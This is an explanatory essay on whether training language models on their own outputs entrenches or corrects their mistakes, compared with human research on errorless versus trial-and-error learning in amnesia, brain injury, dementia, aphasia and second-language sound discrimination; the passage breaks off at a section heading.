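# Whether training on a model's own mistakes entrenches them or corrects them

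## What it means to train a model on its own mistakes

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn from text, and a growing share of that text is their own output, some of which is wrong. Training on an error can make a model repeat it more often or stop making it. Researchers disagree about which result is normal and what determines which one occurs.

A model asked "What is 17 × 24?" ten times might give the correct answer, 408, four times. It might also answer 398 five times, by losing a ten in the working, and 418 once. If its developers then train it on these answers, it may end up answering 398 nine times out of ten or only one time in ten, depending on how they do the training.

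### Probabilities, sampling and the training step

As Ott (2025) explains in *Context Collapse*, a language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This random drawing, called sampling, is why the same question can produce the answer 408 one time and 398 the next. Multiplying the token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text. Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end in the correct answer, 408, gives the model's chance of being right, which is roughly 0.4 here, estimated from only ten samples.

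Sampling answers from a model doesn't change it. In a training step, the software takes a target text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine the scores, to make that text slightly more probable. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the simplest case, in which the model produces a single token. In that case, a training step towards 398 raises its score and lowers all the others, so 408 becomes less probable even without any evidence against it. If the model is trained on all ten answers in exactly the proportions in which it gives them, these changes cancel out on average. The probabilities shift when some answers are selected or given more weight, or when a small sample happens to contain the answers in different proportions.

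In a real model, every question shares the same parameters, so a training step on one answer affects others. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracks a model's confidence in chosen responses during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, targeted set of texts) and describes that confidence changing direction.

### How output gets back into training

*Self-training* means training a model on its own outputs, with or without selecting among them. In the simplest version, all ten answers to 17 × 24 are used as training data. Often, developers want one target per question but have no answer key, so they use a *pseudo-label*, an answer from the model that is treated as correct during training. One kind is a *majority-vote label*, the most frequent answer among many samples. In the example, 398 gets five votes and the next most common answer gets four, so the wrong answer becomes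 the training target.

*Filtered self-training* keeps only the outputs that a verifier accepts. A *verifier* is anything that judges an output right or wrong, such as an answer key, a test suite, a program that checks proofs, or another model. With an answer key, developers train the model on the four solutions that reach 408 and discard the other six. *STaR* (2022), an early and much-copied version, also uses the failures. In *EpiCaR*'s (2026) description of the loop, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the software keeps the reasoning that led to the right answer. Where the model failed, it gets the right answer as a hint and writes new reasoning towards it. The developers then fine-tune on both sets together. The model needs some ability to begin with, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not start the loop even on arithmetic. When guesses are often right, as with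 yes-or-no questions, the filter lets through a lot of bad reasoning.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which checks answers automatically, the model learns from the rejected answers too. In the standard form that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a verifier gives each sampled answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less so. The samples are *on-policy*, meaning that they come from the current model rather than an older version or another source. A widely used variant, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), scores each answer against the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. With four right answers out of ten, each right answer scores about +1.22 and each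 wrong answer about −0.82. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* that if all ten answers are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

*Self-distillation* trains a model to match the output probabilities of a copy of itself, which may have extra information. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the model has to find the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. One copy, the student, gets only the problem and writes an attempt. The other, the teacher, also gets a worked solution ending in 14. The teacher only computes probabilities for the next token at each point in the student's attempt, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward of 1 or 0 is a single score for the whole answer.

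In a *synthetic-data loop*, each generation of models learns partly or wholly from the output of the one before. For example, a model might write a web page containing the error "17 × 24 = 398", which another company's software later collects as training text for a new model. The new model is then trained on the error, though nobody decided that it should be. The standard reference, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), describes *model collapse*, a loss of rare content, diversity or accuracy over the generations. According to Ott's summary, rare content disappears first, while average performance still looks stable.

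### Measuring whether an error hardens

*Entrenchment* is a rise, caused by training, in the probability that the model repeats a given error. *Correction* is a fall in that probability together with a rise in the probability of the right answer. Both are defined for a single question, and anyone who can sample the model can measure them by asking that question many times before and after training and counting the answers. If the right answer is 408 and the model's wrong answer of 398 goes from 50% to 90% of samples, training has entrenched the error. If 398 falls to 10% while 408 rises to 85%, training has corrected it. Training can also replace one error with another. If 398 falls to 10% but 418 rises by the same amount, the model has become more likely to make a different error and no more likely to answer correctly.

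Detecting a change in how often a model gives an answer takes many samples. With 100 samples from before training and 100 from after, a shift of less than about 14 percentage points could be chance if the model initially gave the answer about half the time. Showing that training on these particular answers caused the shift also requires a second copy of the model that had the same training without them.

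Developers seldom report how training changes the rate of particular errors. They report average accuracy over a test, which can rise while some errors become more entrenched. For example, a model's most likely answer might be right on seven of ten questions and wrong on the other three. If training makes each of those answers more likely, the model will repeat its three mistakes more often, but its average accuracy can still rise because it also answers the other seven correctly more often.

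| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer, seven questions | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of a right answer, three questions | 30% | 2% |
| Average accuracy with one try (pass@1) | 51% | 67% |
| At least one right answer in eight tries (pass@8) | 98% | 74% |

The last two rows use the measures most central to this debate. *Pass@1* is the chance that one sampled answer is right. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k samples is right, which equals 1 − (1 − p)^k for a question with success probability p. For 17 × 24, with p = 0.4, pass@1 is 40% and pass@4 is 87%. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at a large k measures what the model can still solve if someone samples many times and checks the results. A drop in pass@k at a large k therefore suggests that right answers to some test questions are disappearing from the model's samples.

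Experiments on single questions show the same pattern. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on one mathematics problem at a time, 25 in all, and rewarded it for confidence, without an answer key. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three, two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The researchers also trained the model separately on each of six problems where the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong. This strengthened the errors on those six, but the model's answers to two problems it had never trained on changed from wrong to right, so a test containing only those two would have shown improvement.

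In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem in whole test sets through training on majority-vote labels. Across three models, 21.6% of problems got markedly worse and 0.7% went from unsolvable to solved, while the usual accuracy figures improved. This comparison somewhat overstates how far losses outnumbered gains. A problem counted as degraded if it started at 50% or better and lost more than 20 points, but as learned only if it rose from under 15% to at least 50%, so one that rose from 20% to 90% counted as neither. The figures for one small model are also inconsistent. More than half its problems on one test reportedly lost 63 points on average, which should have lowered overall accuracy by about 34 points, but the reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The finding that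 average accuracy can rise while many problems get worse is believable, and the single-problem experiments support it, but the exact proportions are unreliable.

### Three views of what self-training does

On one view, practice strengthens whatever the learner practises, including mistakes. Models seem especially vulnerable because sampling produces probable answers more often, which gives training more chances to reinforce them. He et al. proved a version of this claim for majority-vote labels. If the same answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more probable, the model ends up giving that answer every time, whether or not it is correct. Nothing in such a loop could reveal that 398 is wrong. This view implies that developers should keep errors out of the training text and, where possible, prevent the learner from making them at all.

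The opposite view is that a model's own errors, once corrected, are the best teaching material, because they show exactly where that model goes wrong, which someone else's flawless solutions cannot do. A model trained only on such solutions has never had to continue from its own partial mistakes, so when it makes one in use, the errors compound. Zhao and colleagues liken their method to a student who gets a problem wrong, reads the correct solution and works out where the reasoning failed. This argument depends on the model learning from the correction. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* and found that the reported gains often failed to carry over to new problems.

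A third view is that both sides overestimate how much self-training can help or harm. It mostly *sharpens* the model, shifting probability towards answers the model already favours, whether right or wrong. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) start from a theorem of information theory which implies that a model cannot create new information from its own output. Models can still improve because they are often better at judging answers than producing them, and training can turn that judgement into better first attempts. Sharpening looks like correction when the model is more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, but otherwise it entrenches mistakes.

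The theorem covers only self-training without outside feedback. An answer key brings in new information, so experiments are needed to test whether reinforcement learning with an automatic check also does no more than sharpen. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one try, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds, in one case by about nine points at 128 tries. The team read the original model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it solved and found sound reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result, at least on those problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern on a newer model, where training raised the share of problems solved in one try by 2.1 points and lowered the share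 solved within 64 tries from 66.7% to 63.3%.

Other results fit the sharpening account less well. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) argues for sharpening, but in its own training run pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems solved within 256 tries also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds sharpening when the model had already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions, but when reinforcement learning came first, pass@1 and pass@32 both rose.

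*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence. In its run on a standard mathematics test, GRPO raised pass@1 from 64.5% to 77.5% and lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%, which looks like plain sharpening. But results for individual problems showed that the model could now solve some it had failed 256 times before training, while it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The paper attributes this to the choice of training problems. If the model solves a problem even once in eight tries, it would almost certainly solve it in 256, so further training on that problem cannot expand what the model can solve and only narrows its range of solutions. When training used only problems the model had failed in all eight tries, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on the harder tests. Some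 of the "new" solutions may have been rare old ones, since 256 tries would miss an answer with a probability of one in a thousand about three times out of four. This matters little in practice, because a right answer that rare was of no use before training. Sharpening is therefore a good description of self-training without a verifier and a common result of training with one, but training with a verifier can also go beyond sharpening.

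The disagreement between the first two views predates language models. For about thirty years, rehabilitation researchers have run controlled trials on whether people with brain injuries or dementia should be allowed to make mistakes while learning. *Errorless learning* prevents mistakes as far as possible, for instance by giving patients a name to repeat before they can guess. In *trial-and-error learning*, patients guess first and may hear the answer afterwards. These trials can use the same names for both groups and vary whether the patients guess, whereas comparisons between ways of training a model often change the filter, the feedback and the amount of text all at once.

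## The case that practised errors stick

Errorless learning began with animals. In 1963 the psychologist Herbert Terrace trained pigeons to tell two signals apart with very few wrong pecks, and by 1967 other researchers were using the technique with children who had learning difficulties. Page, Wilson and colleagues recount in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?* that it reached people with memory loss largely because of an experiment Baddeley and Wilson (1994) reported in *When implicit learning fails*. Rehabilitation researchers took up the method soon after that report.

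### Guessing a word from its first two letters

Baddeley and Wilson tested 16 people with amnesia, whose brain damage left them barely able to remember recent events, along with healthy older adults and healthy young adults. Participants had to learn which word the experimenter had in mind for each pair of opening letters, and everyone learned some words with errors and some without. *Failures to Learn and their Remediation* (McClelland, 2001) describes the procedure. In the errorless condition, the experimenter said, for example, that the word beginning with QU was QUOTE, and asked the learner to write it down. In the errorful condition, the experimenter gave only the letters and asked for guesses. After four wrong guesses or 25 seconds, the experimenter revealed the word and the learner wrote it down.

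If a learner guessed QUOTE first, the experimenter switched the target to another word, such as QUILL, so that every pair of letters drew at least one wrong guess. In two more rounds with the same targets, a correct first guess counted. By the end, learners had written each right word three times in both conditions, but in the errorful condition they had also guessed wrong ones.

On the first test, the amnesic participants recalled about 70% of the words they had learned without errors and about 30% of those they had guessed at. Over the rest of the nine tests, they kept improving on the errorless words and made little progress on the others. All 16 did better when they learned without errors. The healthy groups also benefited, as Gopi, Wilding and Madan (2022) note in *Memory rehabilitation*, but less.

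This is a large difference, given that learners wrote down the right answer equally often in both conditions. But the design measures only how much harm a wrong guess does once someone has made it. It can't show how often ordinary teaching would lead to wrong guesses, because the experimenter forced them. The right answers were also arbitrary. Nothing about the letters QU makes QUOTE a better answer than QUILL, so learners had no way to work out why a guess was wrong and could only remember that it was.

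Hayman, MacDonald and Tulving (1993) studied errors that a learner was already inclined to make. They gave an amnesic man, KC, joke definitions such as "a talkative featherbrain", for which the answer was PARAKEET. For half the items, KC saw the definition with its answer and judged how easily someone else would grasp the connection. For the other half, he had to guess the answer first. McClelland reports that, for definitions to which KC already had a wrong answer before training, KC later got 67% right if he had only seen the answer and 12% if he had guessed first. His rate of wrong answers fell from 79% to 29% without guessing, but stayed at 79% with guessing. Guessing therefore prevented the correction that KC would otherwise have achieved, but it didn't make his errors more common than they were at the start, so this isn't entrenchment in the strict sense.

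### What a wrong guess leaves behind

Baddeley and Wilson explained their result by two kinds of memory. *Explicit memory* is conscious recollection of an experience. *Implicit memory* affects behaviour without recollection, as when people think of a word more readily because they recently read it, though they have forgotten reading it. Saying QUILL makes QUILL come to mind more easily the next time the letters QU appear, and writing QUOTE does the same for QUOTE. Implicit memory doesn't record which word was right, but a healthy learner also remembers the experimenter rejecting QUILL. Baddeley and Wilson considered eliminating errors in this way one of the main functions of explicit memory. People with amnesia have largely lost that function but still have implicit memory, so their wrong guesses keep competing with the right answer.

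This became a common way to understand the method. Kessels and de Haan's *Implicit learning in memory rehabilitation* (2003), for example, groups errorless learning with other techniques that use amnesic patients' intact implicit learning.

Hunkin and colleagues (1998) disagreed, arguing that preventing errors helps whatever explicit memory a patient has left. After training similar to Baddeley and Wilson's, they gave patients two tests. In one, patients tried to recall the word they had learned from its first two letters, which uses explicit memory. In the other, they saw a fragment such as "– – T – S –" and tried to give any word that fitted, which requires no recollection. Errorless learning helped only on the first test, which seemed to rule out implicit memory as the cause.

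Page and colleagues found a flaw in the second test. A patient might have guessed ARCHES and ARROWS before hearing the right word, ARTIST. Neither wrong guess fits the fragment, so the patient couldn't have repeated them, however strong the tendency to do so. The test therefore couldn't detect the effect Baddeley and Wilson had proposed.

Page and colleagues also questioned the logic of the rival theory. If patients could use explicit memory to tell right answers from wrong ones, their errors would do no harm. Explicit memory could produce an advantage for errorless learning only if it brought both the right and wrong words to mind but left patients unable to say which was right, and such a memory is hard to distinguish from implicit memory.

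They then ran two experiments, with 23 and 20 memory-impaired people, to compare severe with moderate memory loss. If the advantage depended on leftover explicit memory, patients with severe loss should have shown little or no advantage. In the first experiment, when the experimenter asked for the words they had written down, these patients recalled an average of 1.9 words out of six after errorless learning and 0.7 after guessing. In the second, they recalled 2.4 and 0.8. The moderate group gained even more in the first experiment (3.3 against 1.2), but its advantage in the second could have been chance (2.1 against 1.8). It is unclear from these results which group benefits more, but the advantage survived in patients with very little explicit memory, which is hard to reconcile with Hunkin's account.

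Another possible explanation is a failure of *source memory*, the memory of where an item came from. Page and colleagues see this as part of the implicit account, since a patient who finds both QUOTE and QUILL familiar needs to know which one the experimenter supplied. They tested it by asking patients to pick out the words they had written down from a mix that included new words and their own wrong guesses. Patients could tell familiar words from new ones, but they often mistook their old errors for the right answers. Those with moderate memory loss accepted 89% of the right words, 11% of the new words and 76% of their own wrong guesses. Those with severe memory loss accepted 78%, 9% and 50%, respectively.

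In a separate test, patients rated some words for pleasantness and others for how easily they could picture them. Later, for each word they recognised, they had to say which task it had come from. Healthy people were right 91% of the time, the moderate group 68% and the severe group 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Page and colleagues concluded that source memory was virtually absent in the severe group. But the test included only nine patients, so it could easily have missed a weak ability, and the two patient groups did not differ reliably.

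### Hebb's rule

McClelland looked for the cause in the way brain cells change their connections. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one neuron repeatedly helps to fire another, the connection between them grows stronger. In its simplest form, which McClelland (2014) uses in *Learning to discriminate English /r/ and /l/ in adulthood*, the rule is:

Δw = ε × a × b

Here Δw is the change in the strength of the connection, a and b are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, and ε is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If ε is 0.01 and both neurons have an activity of 1, the connection gains 0.01, but if either neuron is inactive, the connection gains nothing. No term in the formula depends on whether the response was right. When the letters QU lead someone to think of QUILL, the connections that produced QUILL grow stronger, which makes QUILL more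 likely next time.

On this account, a patient who guesses wrongly is practising the wrong answer. The hippocampus and nearby regions protect healthy people from this, because they quickly store particular events and can override older habits. Amnesic patients, who have damage there, depend on small changes in other parts of the brain. McClelland suggests that this helps to explain the case of HM, an amnesic patient who tried to learn the meanings of eight rare words. HM seemed to know one of them from the start and failed to learn the other seven in 60 rounds of practice, while healthy people needed only a few rounds. McClelland still expects these patients to need many repetitions to learn arbitrary associations, even if they never guess wrongly.

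Hebb's rule might also explain why healthy adults fail to learn some things. Japanese has a single sound where English has r and l, and many Japanese adults hear the two English sounds as the same. If both sounds activate the one Japanese category, hearing either one strengthens its connection to that category. Living among English speakers could then maintain the confusion.

McClelland and Adam Thomas simulated this with small networks, each with 49 input units and 49 units that represented the sounds. They used a version of Hebb's rule that keeps connections from growing without limit:

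Δw = ε × b × (a − w)

The strength of a connection to an active unit moves towards the activity of the input. With a learning rate (ε) of 0.1, a unit activity (b) of 1 and a current strength of 0.4, an input of 1 raises the strength by 0.06 and an input of 0 lowers it by 0.04. Over many examples, the unit becomes better tuned to the inputs that activated it, so it tends to respond to them again.

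The researchers trained 1,000 networks on patterns representing Japanese sounds, then switched them to patterns for English. All 1,000 kept treating r and l as one sound. Of 1,000 networks trained on the English patterns from the start, about 92% distinguished the two. The learning rule was the same, so the difference came from what the networks had learned first. When the researchers added exaggerated versions of r and l, different enough to activate different units, all the "Japanese" networks separated the sounds within 25 rounds of training. They kept the distinction after the exaggerated versions were removed.

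### Teaching Japanese adults to hear r and l

The simulations led to two predictions. Japanese adults should be able to learn from exaggerated sounds even without being told whether their answers are right. They should learn nothing from sounds they can't already tell apart, however much they practise. McClelland, Thomas and colleagues gave early results in the short 1999 report *Understanding Failures of Learning*. Learners heard computer-altered versions of "rock" and "lock", or "road" and "load", and pressed one button for r and another for l.

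All eight learners who began with exaggerated sounds improved. Eight others practised with a fixed pair that English speakers could easily tell apart but that was hard for them. The four who got feedback all improved. Of the four who got none, the two who were worst at hearing the difference to begin with failed to learn and, if anything, got worse, while the two who were better at it improved quickly. Groups this small can't establish much, but the results suggest that practice helps some learners and fails or harms others, depending on how often they can hear the difference and whether they get feedback.

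McCandliss, Fiez and McClelland (2002) reported a fuller experiment with 40 Japanese adults in *Success and failure in teaching the [r]–[l] contrast to Japanese adults*. Four groups of eight had three training sessions of about 20 minutes, each with 480 trials. A fifth group took only the tests given before and after training. In adaptive training, the sounds started exaggerated, then became harder to tell apart after eight right answers in a row and easier after any mistake. In fixed training, learners heard the same hard pair throughout. Learners who got feedback saw three green ticks after a right answer and three red crosses after a wrong one.

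| Training | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, starting with exaggerated sounds | Clear improvement in all eight learners | Clear improvement |
| Fixed, hard sounds | No more improvement than from taking the tests alone | Clear improvement, by some measures the largest |

The results without feedback are what Hebb's rule predicts. Fixed practice may even have done harm. People who took only the tests became slightly better at telling the sounds apart, while those who also had fixed training without feedback did not. But the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

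The results with feedback contradict the simple rule, in which feedback plays no part. Learners in the fixed group with feedback identified the hard sounds correctly only 59% of the time before training, barely better than guessing, so they must have made many mistakes early on. They still learned at least as well as anyone else. The feedback groups also improved on the pair of words they hadn't practised, which learners without feedback did not do in three days. Because there were only two buttons, a red cross also showed learners the right answer, and that was enough to make the same practice useful.

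Some learners improved with hard practice even without feedback. Four learners from the fixed group without feedback trained for another three days, and three of them improved, although no comparison group took the same extra tests. The simulations offer a possible reason, because networks that received only r and l, with no other sounds competing for the same units, eventually separated the two. An experiment with one pair of words resembles that situation more than everyday English does. In earlier research by other teams, learners who practised with many different words and speakers needed 45 hours of training with feedback to gain 19 percentage points, but their learning carried over to new words.

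McCandliss and colleagues concluded that the Hebbian account was incomplete and favoured versions in which feedback also guides learning. McClelland describes a later model of this kind, in which feedback slightly raises the activity of the right response and lowers that of the wrong one. Hebb's rule then strengthens the right response more. This change was enough to reproduce most of the results, including how quickly the fixed group learned with feedback.

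By 2014, McClelland no longer thought that entrenchment alone could explain why Japanese adults struggle to tell r from l. English speakers distinguish the sounds mainly by the third formant, one of the bands of frequencies that the mouth and throat amplify in speech. Japanese adults who can tell the sounds apart mostly use other cues. Ingvalson, Holt and McClelland tried to teach Japanese adults to use the third formant by playing it alone at first and gradually adding the rest of the sound. Everyone improved at the training task over eight sessions, but only a few did better on a test afterwards, and feedback made little difference.

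The same team also studied 55 Japanese speakers who had moved to the United States as adults. Those who had lived there longer were better at hearing and pronouncing r and l, but they didn't rely on the third formant any more than newcomers did. So adults do keep learning from experience. The model can allow for this, but it doesn't explain why they learn some cues and not the third formant. McClelland suggests that the cause may lie in the timing of speech sounds, which the model doesn't represent. Sounds change more abruptly in Japanese than they do in English r and l.

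### Which patients and tasks benefit

*A comparison of "errorless" and "trial-and-error" learning methods for teaching individuals* (Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2000) reports ten experiments on how far the advantage of errorless learning extends beyond word lists. Errorless learning helped when the test made it easy to retrieve the answer through implicit memory, as when patients were given the first letter of a name they had learned. It didn't help them learn routes or program an electronic organiser, which required explicit recall of new associations. Patients with more severe amnesia benefited more, but possibly only when the test came soon after learning.

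This pattern fits Baddeley and Wilson's explanation, because the first letter of a name works much like the letters QU in their experiment. It also limits what a therapist can expect from the method, since someone who has to find the way to a clinic next week must remember the route over a long delay, with no first letter as a prompt. Gopi and colleagues list successes with names, word lists and remembering to do something when a particular event occurs. But across this family of techniques, they find promising results on the trained material and little carry-over to other tasks or daily life. They also note that teachers can rarely prevent every mistake, so "error-reducing" might be a better name.

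The evidence is weaker for *vanishing cues*, a related technique in which the teacher gives as much of the answer as the patient needs and then removes it letter by letter. In an experiment that Gopi and colleagues describe, memory-impaired patients learned computer terms better this way than by guessing and then seeing the answer. Hunkin and Parkin later failed to reproduce the advantage, as patients improved about equally with both methods. They suggested that their task depended on explicit memory, and Evans and colleagues also found no benefit from preventing errors in tasks of that kind.

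*The benefits of errorless learning in mild cognitive impairment*, a Bangor University thesis, combines ten studies of people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment (a lesser decline in memory and thinking). It finds a moderate advantage for errorless learning over trial and error, but describes the results as tentative.

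## The case that corrected errors teach

The experiments that favour errorless learning mostly involve arbitrary answers and people who soon forget being corrected. When the answers are less arbitrary, or the learner can remember the correction, errors often do no harm and sometimes help.

In *error-based learning*, the teacher plans chances to make mistakes and trains the learner to notice and fix them. If someone forgets to turn on the oven, a therapist using trial and error might point it out, while one using error-based learning would wait to see whether the person noticed, then suggest checking the recipe. The goal is for the person to catch the next mistake alone.

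### Cooking after a brain injury

People with severe brain injuries often fail to notice their own mistakes, and errorless learning, which prevents mistakes, gives them no practice at noticing. *Do People With Severe Traumatic Brain Injury Benefit From Making Errors?* (Ownsworth, Fleming and colleagues, 2017) compared it with error-based learning in a randomised trial of 54 adults. Occupational therapists visited each person at home for eight weekly 90-minute sessions. The first four taught them to cook a stir-fry, and the other four used tasks suited to their own goals, such as running errands in a shopping centre.

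In the error-based group, the therapist first made deliberate mistakes for the participant to spot by checking the recipe. Participants then predicted where they might go wrong, cooked the meal and reviewed how it had gone. When they made a mistake, the therapist waited up to ten seconds for them to notice, then asked them to stop and check where they were, and gave a specific hint only if that failed. In the errorless group, the therapist demonstrated each step, the participant copied it, and the therapist stepped in to prevent mistakes. If a participant still made one, the therapist immediately showed the correct action and the participant repeated it.

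About a week after the last session, participants baked a chocolate cake and made an omelette without help, two tasks neither group had practised. An assessor who didn't know which training they had received counted their errors. Before training, participants had averaged about 48 errors on this test. Afterwards, the error-based group averaged 36.25 and the errorless group 42.57, once the researchers had adjusted for starting scores and education. The difference of about six errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from one error to almost twelve.

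The error-based group also judged their own abilities more accurately, and their caregivers rated them as more competent. But there was no reliable difference between the groups on a test of *far transfer*, the use of a skill on a very different kind of task. Participants had to plan a route around a zoo on a map while following a set of rules. After six months, the groups no longer differed in self-awareness or competence. The researchers didn't repeat the cooking task then, so it is unclear whether the error-based group's advantage on it lasted.

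The trial also had far fewer participants than the 123 planned. The researchers compared ten outcomes without adjusting for the number of comparisons, so some of the lesser findings could be due to chance. The cooking result is stronger because they had named it in advance as their main measure. But it doesn't show that making errors was what helped. The error-based group also learned a routine for checking their work and had to remember the steps for themselves, while the errorless group mostly copied. Ownsworth and colleagues acknowledge that either difference could have mattered.

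### Everyday tasks in dementia

*Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia* (Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger trial, REDALI-DEM, which compared errorless learning with trial and error. The researchers randomly assigned 161 people with mild to moderate dementia, all living at home in Germany, to one of the two methods. Each patient worked with a therapist to choose two everyday tasks they could no longer manage alone, such as making a phone call or writing a shopping list, and practised them in nine one-hour sessions at home.

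The errorless therapists broke each task into steps, demonstrated each step and intervened as soon as they expected a mistake. The other therapists let patients struggle for the first ten minutes, stepping in only if a patient became upset. After that, they asked open questions about what the patient was trying to do and, if that didn't work, explained the correct step.

Assessors scored videos of patients doing the tasks from 1 to 7, where 7 meant doing the task exactly as taught. They didn't know which method each patient had received. The main comparison came at week 16, when the researchers could still assess 140 patients. Patients then had two refresher sessions before the final assessment at week 26.

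| Average score out of 7 | Before training | Week 16 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task, errorless | 3.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| First task, trial and error | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Second task, errorless | 3.1 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Second task, trial and error | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Both groups improved, and the researchers found no reliable difference between them. Some doubt remains, because the errorless group started lower and gained more points by week 16 on both tasks. Part of that extra gain may have occurred because groups that happen to score low at first tend to score closer to average later. The trial is therefore better evidence that people with dementia can learn by trial and error than that the two methods work equally well.

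This is still an important result, because the researchers had expected errorless learning to work better. Most earlier studies were small and taught material of little use to patients, such as artificial word lists. REDALI-DEM was large enough to detect a fairly small difference and tested tasks that patients wanted to do. Voigt-Radloff and colleagues suggest that practical tasks may draw on forms of learning that dementia leaves intact, whether or not patients make mistakes. Both groups also had step-by-step teaching and feedback. Patients in the trial-and-error group eventually got the right instructions, so the trial shows that help can come late but doesn't test whether patients can learn without it.

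### Preventing errors also prevents recall

Trying to remember something strengthens the memory more than studying it again, and psychologists call the deliberate use of this effect *retrieval practice*. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) describes a meta-analysis in which people who took a practice test later scored half a standard deviation higher than people who studied the material again. The advantage was larger when the final test came more than a day later (0.69 standard deviations) than when it came sooner (0.41). If the final test comes immediately after practice, studying again can work better.

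Middleton and Schwartz, in *Errorless Learning and Spaced Retrieval in Cognitive Rehabilitation*, point out that errorless learning usually avoids mistakes by stopping patients from trying to recall the answer. A therapist who shows a picture of a trumpet and immediately says "trumpet" prevents a wrong answer, but the patient only has to repeat the word. Middleton and Schwartz argue that the patient loses the benefit of recalling it, and that this benefit could outweigh the harm from occasional errors.

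Researchers have tested this in people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to find words. *Of Mouses and Mans* (Waller, Yurovsky and Nozari, 2024) describes an experiment in which Middleton and colleagues retrained people with aphasia to name pictures. For some pictures, participants tried to recall the name and then heard it. For others, they heard the name first and repeated it, so they made few mistakes. They learned more when they tried to recall the name first. A second study by the same group found the same advantage, but an earlier study by another team did not.

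Riley and McFarland (2017), in *EEG Error Prediction as a Solution for Combining the Advantages of Retrieval*, conclude from the research on aphasia that errorless learning does no better than methods that allow errors. Errorless learning can produce better performance during a session, and patients tend to prefer it, but retrieval practice seems to bring longer-lasting gains. However, they also cite evidence that patients sometimes learn their own wrong answers during retrieval practice. Tian, Mailend and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Practice and Errorless Learning in Naming*, found that the benefit also varied between people, depending partly on their working memory.

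Riley and McFarland propose using both methods, letting patients try when their brain activity suggests they will succeed and giving them the answer when it suggests they will fail. They recorded brain activity while eight people with aphasia named 900 pictures over three sessions. For seven of them, a statistical model built from the first two sessions predicted, better than chance, which answers in the third would be right. The researchers tested only the prediction, not whether patients would learn more from therapy guided by it.

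### Wrong guesses by healthy learners

Trying to recall an answer helps people learn it even when the attempt fails, provided they then see the answer. Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009), in *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, showed this with questions people were almost certain to get wrong. Some were about invented facts, such as which treaty ended the "Calumet War". In other experiments, participants saw a word such as "whale" and guessed a loosely related one, such as "mammal". The researchers excluded the few correct guesses. People remembered the answers better when they first guessed wrongly than when they read the question and answer together.

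Baddeley and Wilson's experiment with word beginnings also forced wrong guesses and then gave the answer, but guessing made learning worse, even for healthy people. The type of answer might explain the difference. "Whale" and "mammal" have a connection that a learner can use, and guessing may bring to mind related ideas that make the answer easier to remember. The pairs of letters had no such connection to their answers. But this can't be the whole explanation, because guessing also helped with the invented treaties, whose names nobody could have known.

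The learner also needs to see the right answer. According to Fraundorf and colleagues, telling people only whether they were right brings little or no benefit, while showing them the correct answer helps. Adding an explanation usually makes no further difference. Without any feedback, a test strengthens the answers people recall correctly and does nothing for the ones they miss. Ticks and crosses were enough in the experiments on English r and l because there were only two buttons, so a cross also revealed the correct answer.

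The *delta rule*, a simple model of learning from errors, shows why the right answer matters. As Waller and colleagues explain, it changes connections according to the gap between the response a learner produced and the one they should have produced:

Δw = ε × a × (t − b)

The symbols mean the same as in Hebb's rule, where b is the activity of the receiving unit. The new term, t, is the activity that unit should have had. Suppose a picture of several mice activates "mouses" at 0.8 and "mice" at 0.2, with a equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01. If a parent then says "mice", t is 1 for "mice" and 0 for "mouses". The connection to "mice" increases by 0.008 and the connection to "mouses" decreases by the same amount. Under Hebb's rule, the child's attempt alone would add 0.008 to "mouses" and only 0.002 to "mice". The same mistake can therefore become stronger or weaker, depending on whether the learner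 uses the correction. If the parent said only "wrong", the child would know to weaken "mouses" but not which word to strengthen.

### Confident errors

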